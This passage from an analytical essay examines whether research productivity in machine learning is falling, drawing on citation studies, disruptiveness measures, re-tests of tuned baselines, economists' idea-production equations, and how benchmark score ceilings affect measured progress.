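*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) might have led us to expect a steady rise. Chu and Evans studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, including AI, which was one of the ten largest. They argue that when too many papers appear at once, readers can't consider each one on its merits, so they fall back on well-known work.

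Citations can become more concentrated as a field grows, as they did in electrical and electronic engineering. When the field published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of its citations. At 100,000 papers a year they received 16.7%, while the share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%. The list of most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 and the next year's is about 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

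Chu and Evans found that field size had an effect beyond the passage of time, but they say they can't rule out other causes. If they are right, a good paper gets less attention in a crowded field than it would in a small one. Citations would then understate how good recent papers are. But a paper that nobody notices contributes less to other people's research, so in a practical sense it is worth less.

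### An index that was bound to fall

Ma and colleagues also report a direct link between growth and declining impact. They define an index called Quality-Quantity Elasticity, which divides the growth in a conference's citations by the growth in its papers:

- index = (citations this year ÷ citations last year) ÷ (papers this year ÷ papers last year)

A value above 1 means citations grew faster than papers. The index fell over time at all seven conferences, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the conferences' scholarly impact has not grown in proportion to their size.

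The conclusion depends on which citations go into the index. NAACL doesn't meet every year, so it has no papers in the data for 2017 or 2020, but the table lists 4,452 citations for it in 2017 and 21,370 in 2020. Each year's figure must therefore count the citations received that year by all the papers the conference has published since 2014. That total starts near zero in 2014, so it has to grow very quickly at first and more slowly later.

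Suppose a conference publishes 100 papers every year, and each paper receives 10 citations a year from then on. The conference receives 1,000 citations in the first year, 2,000 in the second and 3,000 in the third. The number of papers never changes, so the index falls from 2 in the second year to 1.5 in the third and 1.11 in the tenth, even though every paper is as good as the last.

Much of the reported fall is probably of this kind. At EMNLP, another language conference, the index fell from 7.7 in 2015 to 0.94 in 2024. Ma and colleagues checked nine research areas separately, and in eight of them the index was significantly lower in years with more papers. But we would expect that result anyway, because the number of papers rose almost every year and the index was bound to fall over time.

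The study's negative values are also misleading, because the index turns negative whenever a conference shrinks. In 2017, ACL accepted 16% fewer papers and its citations rose by 70%, so it scored −2.0, which the study describes as a sharp mismatch.

The yearly citation totals are more useful when divided by the number of papers that could have been cited. The table below does this for four conferences, counting every paper since 2014.

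| Citations received that year, per paper published since 2014 | ICLR | NeurIPS | ACL | AAAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 32 | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| 2018 | 51 | 19 | 18 | 8 |
| 2020 | 54 | 23 | 20 | 11 |
| 2022 | 41 | 20 | 20 | 11 |
| 2024 | 37 | 21 | 19 | 11 |

The figure rose up to 2020 partly because the data start in 2014, and the earliest papers needed time to become known. Since 2020 it has been roughly flat at three of the conferences and has fallen by about a third at ICLR, which accepted 685 papers in 2020 and 2,261 in 2024. ICLR may have become less selective as it grew, or its papers may be younger on average.

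These figures are rough. For NeurIPS, the yearly citations add up to only 62% of the total that Ma and colleagues give for the conference, and for ICLR, 57%. The totals include some citations from 2025, but the gap for NeurIPS is more than twice the number of citations its papers received in all of 2024, so some citations are probably missing from the yearly data. Even so, the table shows no sign of the steep decline that the index suggests, or of any gain for the average paper since 2020.

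### The dispute over disruptiveness

Another approach looks at the pattern of citations instead of their number. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less "disruptive" since the middle of the twentieth century. They call a paper disruptive if later work cites it without citing the older work it built on. The measure is

(i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

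where i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. A score of 1 means that the paper completely displaced its predecessors, and −1 means that it only reinforced them.

Petersen and colleagues object that longer reference lists push the score towards zero. If i is 8, j is 2 and k is 10, the score is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3. If researchers then add more references to their papers and k rises to 90, the score drops to 0.06, although the original paper has not changed. After controlling for this and other changes in citing habits, Petersen and colleagues found that the trend between 1995 and 2015 was no bigger than noise.

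Vincent Holst and colleagues reported in *Nature* in August 2026 that many of the papers with a perfect score had that score because the database listed no references for them. When they looked up a hundred of these papers, 93 did have references, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. Such errors were more common among older papers, which made past research look more disruptive than it was.

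Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains when they use the critics' own data and leave out papers without references. They estimate that disruptiveness fell between 1945 and 2010 by about the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also found that the critics' data included millions of editorials, obituaries and books that would not be expected to have references.

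Most of this dispute concerns years before the deep learning boom, and the few results for AI are mixed. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. (Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote this list.) One of the exceptions found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, while another study found that AI patents became less disruptive over two decades.

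*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared the work each ICLR paper built on with the work that later built on it, and found no steady decline in this measure between 2017 and 2025. But a 2021 paper that helped shape modern image generators ranked in only the 26th percentile, so the measure may miss important work that extends an existing line of research.

The share of disruptive papers can also fall without their number falling. One study in the list found that the share fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. The number of scientists grew over that period, so there would still be fewer such papers per scientist.

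### Do reported improvements survive a fair test?

Many machine learning papers propose a new method and report that it beats older ones. The result depends heavily on hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how much the model changes at each step. Researchers have good reason to tune their own method carefully and much less reason to tune the older ones. In a re-test, every method gets the same amount of tuning.

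**Language models (2017).** *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, by Melis and colleagues, re-tested the LSTM, a network design from 1997, against two newer designs with better reported results: the recurrent highway network and a design produced by an automated search. When an automatic tuner chose the hyperparameters for all three, the LSTM outperformed both newer designs.

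Merity and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, independently found much the same thing. Their well-tuned LSTM beat the previous best result by about 1 point of perplexity on one standard test and 0.1 on another. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.)

These LSTMs set new records, so the progress on the benchmarks was real. But the re-tests showed that the gains came from better tuning and better ways of preventing a model from memorising its training data, and that the new designs had contributed less than their papers claimed. A field can therefore make steady measured progress while many of its papers are worth less than they appear. Automatic tuning also uses a lot of computing power, so hardware accounts for some of the gains.

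**Image generators (2018).** Lucic and colleagues re-tested generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Researchers had published many variants of the original design. *Running Fast, Standing Still*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the original performed as well as the newer versions when given more computing power for hyperparameter search.

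**Network pruning (2020).** Pruning removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller and reduce the computation it needs. According to the same summary, Blalock and colleagues concluded that pruning methods had not improved in a decade, despite many claims of progress. Part of the problem was that papers used inconsistent benchmarks and measures, which made it hard to show progress but also hard to rule it out. The summary also describes a review of document search systems in which recent models failed to outscore one from 2009 on a standard test.

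The methods tested in these studies are now mostly out of date, but unequal tuning is still a problem. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) re-tuned a family of networks that predict how physical systems change over time. The published scores for these networks, which later researchers could use as baselines, had involved little or no tuning of the individual models. Comparing a carefully tuned new method with those scores could change the apparent gap by orders of magnitude. The paper warns against using its own improved scores as targets, because they also depend on how long the tuning search ran.

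*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared algorithms that learn which actions to take, trying up to 200 combinations of hyperparameters for each algorithm on each dataset. In tasks with continuous movement, most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50 attempts, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. Even a careful researcher who stops when the scores level off may therefore have a good model but be wrong about which algorithm is best. Many research groups also can't run 200 attempts per comparison.

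A third paper, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), measured the effect of choosing hyperparameters using the test set instead of separate validation data. This changed the ranking of 18 of 40 models, though none of those tested on CIFAR-10, a popular set of small images. The comparison was deliberately unfair, so it shows how much this kind of cheating could matter, but not how common it is.

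### What a failed method is worth

A method that doesn't beat its rivals can still be useful. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) argues that other researchers may be able to fix or extend an unsuccessful idea, and that understanding why it failed can lead to better methods. If ten groups each try a different variant and one works, the nine failures were part of the search that found it. On this view, a re-test that finds no improvement doesn't show that the original paper was a waste of time.

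But other researchers benefit from a failure only if they know about it. Karl and colleagues point out that new methods that fail to beat existing ones rarely get published, so other groups may spend time and computing power on ideas that have already failed. It is worse when poor tuning makes a failed method look like a success, since other people may try to build on it.

Some published work seems to have had little practical value. Karl and colleagues cite a review that identified 2,212 studies of models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course, and examined the 62 most promising. None of the models was clinically useful. But researchers wrote those papers quickly in an emergency, and clinical use is a much harder standard to meet than beating a benchmark.

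Re-test results also may not represent the whole field, because the areas that have been re-tested are probably weaker than average. Researchers are more likely to re-test an area if they already suspect a problem, and a re-test that overturns well-known claims is more interesting to publish than one that confirms them. Re-tests can also miss major advances. Melis and colleagues identified designs that failed to beat the LSTM, but their re-test didn't cover the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer had appeared a month earlier, in June 2017, and went on to replace the LSTM almost everywhere.

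Re-tests show that a count of papers overstates the number of real improvements. But the overstatement would have to have grown to make output per researcher in the later years look better than it is. Re-testing random samples of claims from 2012 and 2024 under the same rules would show whether it has. Nobody appears to have done this.

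## How do economists test whether ideas are getting harder to find?

Economists who study research productivity often skip papers and citations altogether. They measure how quickly a technology improves and divide that by the research effort behind it. If the ratio falls over time, they conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. The best-known work of this kind is by four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who start from a simple identity:

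- growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Economists define research productivity as the rate at which a technology improves divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers make a technology 5% better each year, and later it takes 200 to achieve the same 5%, research productivity has halved. Economists can test whether research productivity stays constant, as many theories of economic growth assume. If it did, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology improving at the same percentage rate forever.

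The assumption fails badly for the United States as a whole. In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s. Growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment, fell by less than half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, mostly because effort rose.

A national average could be misleading, though. If the number of researchers and the number of products they work on both double, each product has as many researchers as before. Research productivity could then be constant for every product but seem to fall for the economy as a whole, so Bloom and colleagues also examined individual technologies, including crops, medicines and computer chips.

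### Eighteen times the effort for the same doubling

Bloom and colleagues' most striking case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind this growth rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. They assumed a steady 35% instead of measuring growth each year, but any slowdown would make the decline in research productivity steeper.

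The 18-fold figure is based on research spending rather than a headcount. Bloom and colleagues added up the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment manufacturers, using patents to estimate how much of each conglomerate's spending went on semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average earnings of American men with at least four years of college. If those earnings were $50,000, a company that spent $100 million on research would count as 2,000 effective researchers, even if it employed 800 and spent the rest on machines. The OECD notes that this is the number of scientists the money could have hired, and that it includes spending on equipment and materials.

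The way researchers are counted affects how tools change measured productivity. When a laboratory buys graphics chips, the purchase adds to its effective researchers, so research productivity rises only if the chips achieve more than the same money would have achieved if spent on salaries. A free framework such as PyTorch adds no spending, so any benefit appears as higher research productivity. If we divide output by headcount instead, as most studies of machine learning do, both the chips and the framework raise measured productivity. A fall in output per head is therefore harder to dismiss than a fall in output per effective researcher, because it happened even though each person had more equipment.

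### Percentages or absolute gains?

"Falling research productivity" here means less percentage growth per researcher, though each researcher may still be adding more in absolute terms. Suppose 100 researchers raise some measure from 10 to 20, and 200 researchers later raise it from 20 to 40. Percentage growth per researcher has halved, but the absolute gain per researcher is the same. If it takes only 150 researchers to get from 20 to 40, the absolute gain per researcher has risen by a third while research productivity has fallen by a third.

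The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, thought percentages were an odd measure. By DeLong's count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, to about 32 million times its original level. The next doubling would add 32 million times the original density, whereas the first had added an amount equal to it. An early draft by Bloom and colleagues put the increase in researchers at 25-fold, which DeLong did not find surprising. On these figures, each researcher was adding over a million times as much density as a researcher in the early 1970s. In *Should-Read* (2017), DeLong accepted that ideas were getting harder to find on Bloom and colleagues' specification but asked why that specification should be the benchmark.

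Ideas have no natural unit, so Bloom and colleagues followed a convention in growth theory under which one idea improves a technology by a fixed percentage. They note that patent numbers for most of the twentieth century fit it. The convention also lets them directly test growth theories in which a permanent increase in the number of researchers permanently raises the growth rate. That is only possible if percentage growth per researcher stays constant. They concede that their definition is a convenience, and that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

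Percentage growth seems a natural measure of progress in algorithmic efficiency, because each doubling lets a fixed budget do twice as much, whatever the starting point. It makes less sense for other measures, such as the Elo ratings of chess programs, which are based on the results of games. For the chess program Stockfish, a gain of about 99 Elo points is equivalent to doubling the computer's speed. Going from 3,000 to 3,099 points is therefore a rise of 3.3% in Elo but 100% in efficiency. A program that gained 99 points every year would show falling percentage growth in Elo but steady percentage growth in efficiency. The choice of scale can therefore create or remove a decline in research productivity, and machine learning benchmarks, many of which have a maximum score of 100%, have no obviously correct scale.

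### An equation that separates difficulty from crowding

Growth per researcher is a single number, and it can fall for several reasons. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had proposed an equation in 1995 that separates them. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it in this form:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

- A is the level of the technology, such as the density of a chip or the efficiency of a program.
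- I is research effort.
- λ (lambda) describes crowding. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.5, doubling effort raises growth by only 41%, because people duplicate each other's work. If it is 0, effort makes no difference.
- β (beta) describes rising difficulty. If β is 0, progress never gets harder. If it is 1, the growth that a given effort produces halves each time the technology doubles.
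- θ (theta) is a multiplier for everything else that makes research faster or slower.

Bloom and colleagues mostly set λ to 1. They argue that dividing spending by wages already allows for less talented recruits, who earn less, and that economists don't agree on a better value. A lower λ would make the fall in research productivity smaller but wouldn't reverse it.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r. To see what it means, suppose a technology grows at a steady rate. The right-hand side of the equation must then stay constant too, so the drag from rising difficulty has to cancel the push from rising effort:

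β × growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of I

Rearranging this gives r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of I. If r is 0.5, each 1% increase in effort improves the technology by 0.5% in the long run.

With λ set to 1, Bloom and colleagues' 2017 estimate of β is only 0.2 for Moore's Law, against 3.4 for the whole economy (3.1 in the published version). That makes r about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy. Yet research productivity fell faster for chips, by 6.8% a year against 5.3%. β is still lower for chips because they became roughly three million times as dense between 1971 and 2014, while research productivity fell only 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so quickly because research effort rose so quickly, which advanced the technology and made the next improvement harder.

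The same could happen in machine learning, where the number of authors grew far faster than the chip industry's research effort. A steep fall in percentage growth per researcher would not by itself mean the field was close to running out of ideas.

### Where better tools fit

A tool can raise θ, or it can raise I by increasing each researcher's effective effort. Suppose an assistant lets each of 100 researchers run twice as many experiments, and the extra experiments are the kind a second team of 100 would have run. The tool has then doubled I. With λ at 0.5, growth rises by only 41%, because many of the new experiments repeat work that someone else is doing. If a tool instead makes each experiment twice as informative without adding to the duplication, it doubles θ, and growth doubles. When λ is 1, there is no crowding, and the two kinds of tool have the same effect.

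A hypothetical field shows how θ, λ and β combine. At first it has 100 researchers, and its technology improves by 10% a year. Some years later it has four times as many researchers, its technology is four times as advanced, and better tools have doubled θ. Both λ and β are 0.5.

| Change | Effect on growth | Growth per year | Growth per 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 10% | 10 points |
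| Four times the researchers (λ) | × 4^0.5 = 2 | 20% | 5 points |
| Technology four times as advanced (β) | × 4^(−0.5) = 0.5 | 10% | 2.5 points |
| Better tools (θ) | × 2 | 20% | 5 points |

Growth per researcher has halved, even though the tools doubled what the researchers could achieve. Without the tools it would have fallen by three-quarters.

Now suppose that the tools were useless and there was no crowding, so θ stayed the same and λ was 1. Four times the researchers would raise growth from 10% to 40%, and rising difficulty would halve it to 20%. The start and end points are the same as in the table, so someone who knew only the number of researchers, the level of the technology and its growth rate in those two years could not tell whether the tools had helped.

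Comparing growth per researcher before and long after a one-time improvement in tools would also miss the improvement's lasting benefit. If tools double θ once and then stop improving, the technology grows faster for a while. But this also makes further progress harder sooner, and growth gradually returns to its long-run rate, which is r times the growth rate of effort. The technology still ends up twice as advanced as it would have been without the tools if β is 1, and four times as advanced if β is 0.5.

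If tools keep improving, they do raise the long-run growth rate, which becomes:

(growth rate of θ + λ × growth rate of I) ÷ β

Suppose λ and β are both 1, and effort and θ each grow by 10% a year. The technology then grows by 20% a year. Dividing that by the growth in effort would give an r of 2 instead of the true value of 1, because it would attribute the growth caused by the tools to the extra researchers.

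### Testing the equation on the American economy

Bloom and colleagues assumed a value for λ and used it to calculate β. Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate both from the data, starting with Bloom and colleagues' series for the American economy. That series covers 1948 to 2014, which gives 66 yearly changes, normally plenty for an equation with so few unknowns.

Research effort and the economy's productivity rose almost together, with a correlation of 0.974. When effort climbs steadily and productivity grows at a constant rate, there are two possible explanations. Researchers may matter a great deal, with rising difficulty cancelling out their growing numbers. Or neither researchers nor difficulty may matter, and productivity may grow steadily for other reasons. Both explanations fit the data, so to choose between them we would need years in which effort and productivity didn't rise together.

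Erdil and colleagues quantify the loss of information. As a rule of thumb, the effective number of observations for estimating λ and β separately is the actual number multiplied by one minus the square of the correlation. Here that is 66 × (1 − 0.974²), or about three, so nearly seven decades of data are about as useful for this purpose as three unrelated observations.

Their best estimates were 1.33 for λ and 5.42 for β, with standard errors of roughly 0.8 and 2.5. When they tested whether effort had any effect, the p-value was 0.13, meaning that if effort had no effect, evidence at least this strong would still appear about 13% of the time. The usual threshold is 5%. They also repeated the estimate on 100 simulated versions of the data, and in six of them λ was negative, which would mean that adding researchers slowed progress.

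The data are too weak to show that researchers matter, but there are plenty of other reasons to believe they do, including the fact that somebody has to invent things. If we accept that effort matters, the estimate of r holds up fairly well. The fitted value is about 0.25, and dividing the growth rates, 1.41% by 5.15%, gives 0.27. Erdil and colleagues accept that the evidence for rising difficulty is sound under this assumption, but they deny that these data can establish the assumption itself.

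The same problem can arise in machine learning, because the number of researchers, computing power and the quality of models have all risen steeply since 2012. This will make it harder to isolate the effect of tools.

### Testing it on a chess program

Erdil and colleagues had more success with Stockfish, a free chess program that its contributors update frequently. The contributors test proposed changes on a shared platform called Fishtest, which publishes how many tests it completes each day. Erdil and colleagues used this number to measure research effort. To measure output, they converted Stockfish's Elo gains between 2013 and 2024 into efficiency gains, which gave them about 255 observations.

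Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the whole equation gave an r of 0.825. If r is 2.4, a 10% increase in testing would eventually make Stockfish about 24% more efficient, compared with about 8% if r is 0.825.

Dividing the growth rates gives the wrong answer here because research accumulates. If the number of tests per day never changed, contributors would still find improvements, though more and more slowly, so efficiency would keep rising. Dividing that rise by zero growth in effort would give an infinite r. The method works when both effort and technology have been growing exponentially for a long time, or when λ is large. For Stockfish, λ was only 0.39, so doubling the tests speeds up progress by about 31%. The estimate of β was 0.48, so each doubling of efficiency cuts the progress from a given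 number of tests by about 28%.

This time the effect of effort was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.004. Effort and efficiency were less closely correlated than in the American data, which made the effect of effort easier to estimate. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the equation to the first 80% of the observations and used it to predict the rest. A version that included effort predicted slightly better than one that left it out.

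They still call the evidence weak. Contributors may run more tests when they have promising ideas to try, so progress could cause effort as well as result from it. They found no good way to correct for this. A large part of the gain also came in one jump in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions. The number of tests per day does little to explain that idea.

There is another limitation for our purposes. Tests use computers, so the Stockfish result concerns the return on experiments and not on people. If each contributor now runs more tests than in 2013, progress per contributor could have risen even though progress per test fell. (The same paper has a more tentative estimate for computer vision, which does use a count of authors but has only one average rate of progress to go on.)

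### Which effort should count?

Every result so far depends on having the right measure of effort. Alexey Guzey and colleagues criticised Bloom and colleagues on this point in 2021. According to Erdil and colleagues, the critics argued that reasonable changes to the measure overturn the findings, especially for Moore's Law. Erdil and colleagues think their result for the American economy strengthens the criticism, because a well-chosen measure of effort should have shown a clear connection to growth. Shkliarevsky (2022) recounts in *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?* that Guzey also objected to generalising from a few selected industries, and concluded that we don't really know whether research productivity is falling.

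Bloom and colleagues had tried several measures themselves:

| Technology and measure of effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Chips, main estimate | fell 18-fold |
| Chips, counting only the share of R&D that matches each firm's semiconductor patents | fell 8-fold |
| Chips, Intel alone | fell 347-fold |
| Cancer, counting all publications | fell 1.2-fold |
| Cancer, counting only clinical trials | fell 4.8-fold |
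| Cotton, first measure | fell 3.4% a year |
| Cotton, second measure | rose 1.3% a year |

Intel's figure is so extreme because the company was tiny in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending. For chips, there is a decline whatever the measure, and the blog Nintil reports that the conclusion holds for any choice of R&D measure. That seems true of most of the cases, but not of cotton. The size of the decline does depend on the measure.

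In the cancer figures, research productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell, which led Bloom and colleagues to suggest that ideas in some fields may get easier to find before they get harder. A young field such as deep learning could plausibly go through a similar early phase.

New fields are also where the choice of measure matters most, as Erdil and colleagues point out. Suppose deep learning grew from 100 researchers to 10,000 while AI as a whole grew from 20,000 to 60,000. Counting only deep learning researchers, effort rose 100-fold and productivity seems to have collapsed. Counting all AI researchers, effort only tripled, and the same progress might even look like a rise in productivity. Neither count includes the engineers who designed the faster graphics chips that machine learning depended on. Bloom and colleagues left out the falling price of artificial light because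 of a similar difficulty. Electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and the researchers didn't know how to add up the research behind them.

In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the same year's researchers, even though research adds to a stock of knowledge that pays off over many years and gradually loses its value. They don't dispute that research effort in agriculture has risen much faster than productivity growth, but they do dispute that this shows ideas are getting harder to find. A fixed delay alone can't explain a steady decline in measured research productivity. If research takes ten years to pay off and effort doubles every ten years, the calculation uses twice as many researchers as it should every year, which doesn't affect the trend. To produce a decline,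 the delay would have to lengthen or effort would have to accelerate. Effort in machine learning did accelerate after 2015, but delays there are presumably much shorter than for a new variety of wheat.

Choosing a different measure of output can also reverse the result. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) presents a study of patenting by all US firms over 45 years, which found that patents per unit of R&D had been rising. The study treats patents as ideas and looks separately at how ideas turn into growth. But patents have some of the same weaknesses as papers. Firms can split one invention into several patents, and changes in the law can alter how many they file. The result may mean that ideas are no harder to find, or that each patent now represents a smaller idea.

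### Are new researchers as able as the old ones?

A field that expands quickly may have to recruit less suitable people, which would lower output per researcher even if ideas were no harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the workforce in research tripled.

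Ekerdt and Wu inferred researchers' ability from their earnings. People who left research for other work had earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that people on the borderline between research and another career are less able than the average researcher. They combined this with the widening spread of researchers' pay to estimate how ability had changed as research expanded. Most of the estimated fall in average ability came from the growth of college education, but the share of graduates who became researchers declined, which slightly raised the average.

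Dividing R&D spending by wages should in principle adjust for differences in researchers' ability, because a less able recruit is paid less and so counts for less. But Bloom and colleagues used the average pay of male graduates. If the average graduate has become less able, that pay rises too slowly, and dividing by it overstates how many researchers the spending buys. They acknowledged that graduates' ability might have changed, and got similar results when they divided by national income per person instead.

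A later version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data up to 2021, attributes half of the decline in research productivity to the fall in researchers' average ability. Bloom and colleagues estimated that productivity in the whole economy fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. If researchers' ability halved over roughly that period, the remaining fall would still be about fourfold. Part of the original decline would be temporary, however, because average ability should stop falling once research stops taking a growing share of the workforce.

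Patents offer some support. Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compared inventors over their first ten years of patenting, adjusting for the year of each patent. Those who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. But Ekerdt and Wu caution that the later inventors may have had less experience, or needed longer to learn what was already known.

The American result may not apply to machine learning. It comes mainly from the expansion of college education, which happened over decades. Machine learning grew much faster, partly by drawing in people who were already researchers elsewhere, and high salaries may have attracted unusually able ones. Newcomers to machine learning do publish much less than continuing authors, but for the reasons already given, that gap is weak evidence about their ability.

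## Do vision and language benchmark scores rise more slowly per researcher?

Progress per researcher on vision and language benchmarks slowed in the years up to 2020. The number of researchers grew about tenfold, but scores didn't rise any faster. The main evidence is Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, which applies the economists' method to machine learning.

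Besiroglu collected results on 93 benchmarks, most of them in vision and language. According to What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of similar studies, Besiroglu inferred research effort in each subfield from the number of different people who had published on it, either on arXiv or in the publication index Web of Science. In computer vision, which had 56 measures of progress, research effort rose about tenfold with no visible increase in the rate of improvement. The same was true of language and of machine learning on graphs, meaning data about how things are linked, such as the atoms in a molecule.

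### A fall of 4% to 26% a year

Besiroglu estimated an equation of the kind Jones proposed, in which λ measures crowding and β measures rising difficulty. Crowding was strong, but past progress helped later researchers somewhat. On balance, research productivity fell by 4% to 26%, depending on the subfield and the version of the equation.

The declines of 4% to 26% must be yearly rates. If productivity had fallen by only 26% in total, ten times as many researchers would have made progress more than seven times as fast, but progress did not speed up. Research productivity halves about every 17 years at a 4% yearly decline and every 2.3 years at 26%. The 6.8% a year that Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips is near the low end of this range.

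Past progress can increase absolute gains even while research productivity falls, because productivity is measured in percentage growth. If β is 0.5, doubling the technology level raises the yearly absolute gain by 41%, but the gain would have to double to keep percentage growth steady. Past progress reduces the absolute gain only if β is above 1.

Crowding could explain much of the decline. If λ were 0.5, for example, ten times as many researchers would make progress only 3.2 times as fast, so progress per researcher would fall by about two-thirds even if the problems got no harder. Rising difficulty would then need to offset only that 3.2-fold increase.

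Karl and colleagues argue that machine learning is so crowded that even researchers in specialised areas are bound to work on the same problems and reach similar conclusions. Preregistration, in which researchers announce an experiment before running it, might reveal some of this overlap, but it hasn't become common in the field.

The split between crowding and difficulty is less certain than the overall decline because effort and technology rose together, as they did in the American data that Erdil and colleagues studied. The 93 benchmarks help less than 93 independent ones would, since benchmarks in the same subfield share one count of authors.

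### Were all those researchers working on the benchmarks?

Some authors who publish on computer vision may not be trying to raise any of the 56 measured scores. What's New Under the Sun discusses a similar objection to studies of crops, that some researchers work on drought resistance instead of yields. Research effort on corn rose between 6-fold and 20-fold, so productivity could have stayed constant only if the share aimed at yields fell by 83% to 95%, which the review describes as implausible.

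The same calculation for computer vision requires a 90% fall in the share of researchers whose work improves the measured scores. A fall that large is easier to believe here than for corn, because machine learning researchers kept creating new benchmarks. If ten times as many researchers worked on ten times as many benchmarks, each benchmark would get no more attention than before. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, gathered 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public repository of results. The number in use began to rise in 2013, and by 2020 researchers were reporting new results on 1,100 vision benchmarks and 432 language benchmarks.

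Researchers can also abandon a benchmark, which Ott and colleagues list among the reasons a record score may stop rising. Research productivity on that benchmark then seems to collapse, because the score stays the same while the subfield's author count keeps rising.

But researchers didn't spread out evenly across benchmarks. Of the language datasets with their first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined, and the figure for vision was almost the same. Work on one benchmark may also contribute to progress on others, because a network that is better at labelling photographs is often a good starting point for one that finds objects in them. The growing number of benchmarks probably explains part of the measured tenfold decline, but is unlikely to explain nearly all of it.

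The author count also includes many newcomers and occasional co-authors, so actual effort may have risen less than tenfold. But progress per author fell even though growing computing power should have raised scores.

### When one point is worth ten

Accuracy can't go above 100%, so gains measured in percentage points have to shrink eventually. A model that goes from 80% to 90% halves its errors, from 20 in every 100 answers to 10. Going from 98% to 99% also halves the errors, from 2 to 1, but the gain is only one percentage point instead of ten.

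The table shows an invented benchmark, starting at 80% accuracy, on which errors halve every year while the number of researchers doubles.

| Year | Accuracy at end of year | Researchers | Points gained per 100 researchers | Halvings of the error rate per 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 95% | 200 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 400 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 98.75% | 800 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

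Progress per researcher falls 64-fold when measured in percentage points but 8-fold when measured in halvings of the error rate. The additional factor of 8 comes from the ceiling on benchmark scores. If the number of researchers had stayed at 100, progress per researcher would have fallen 8-fold in points and not at all in halvings.

Besiroglu adjusted the estimates to account for the maximum possible benchmark score, and most of the decline in research productivity remained. This rules out the simplest explanation, that researchers were as productive as ever but scores had less and less room to rise.

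Such an adjustment, however, requires an accurate estimate of the highest achievable score. Ott and colleagues note that even a perfect model may never score 100%, because some of the test's answers are wrong. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's labels are wrong and no model can score above 98%. Going from 96% to 97% reduces the counted errors by a quarter, from 4% to 3%, but it removes half of the errors that a model could have avoided. A correction that assumed a ceiling of 100% would still understate late progress.

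Scores also have a floor, which is often above zero. On a test with two equally common answers, a model that guesses at random gets 50%. Ideally, someone would measure every benchmark's floor with a trivial program and its ceiling with human experts. Ott and colleagues say that this information doesn't exist for the vast majority of benchmarks.

### Smaller steps with each new record

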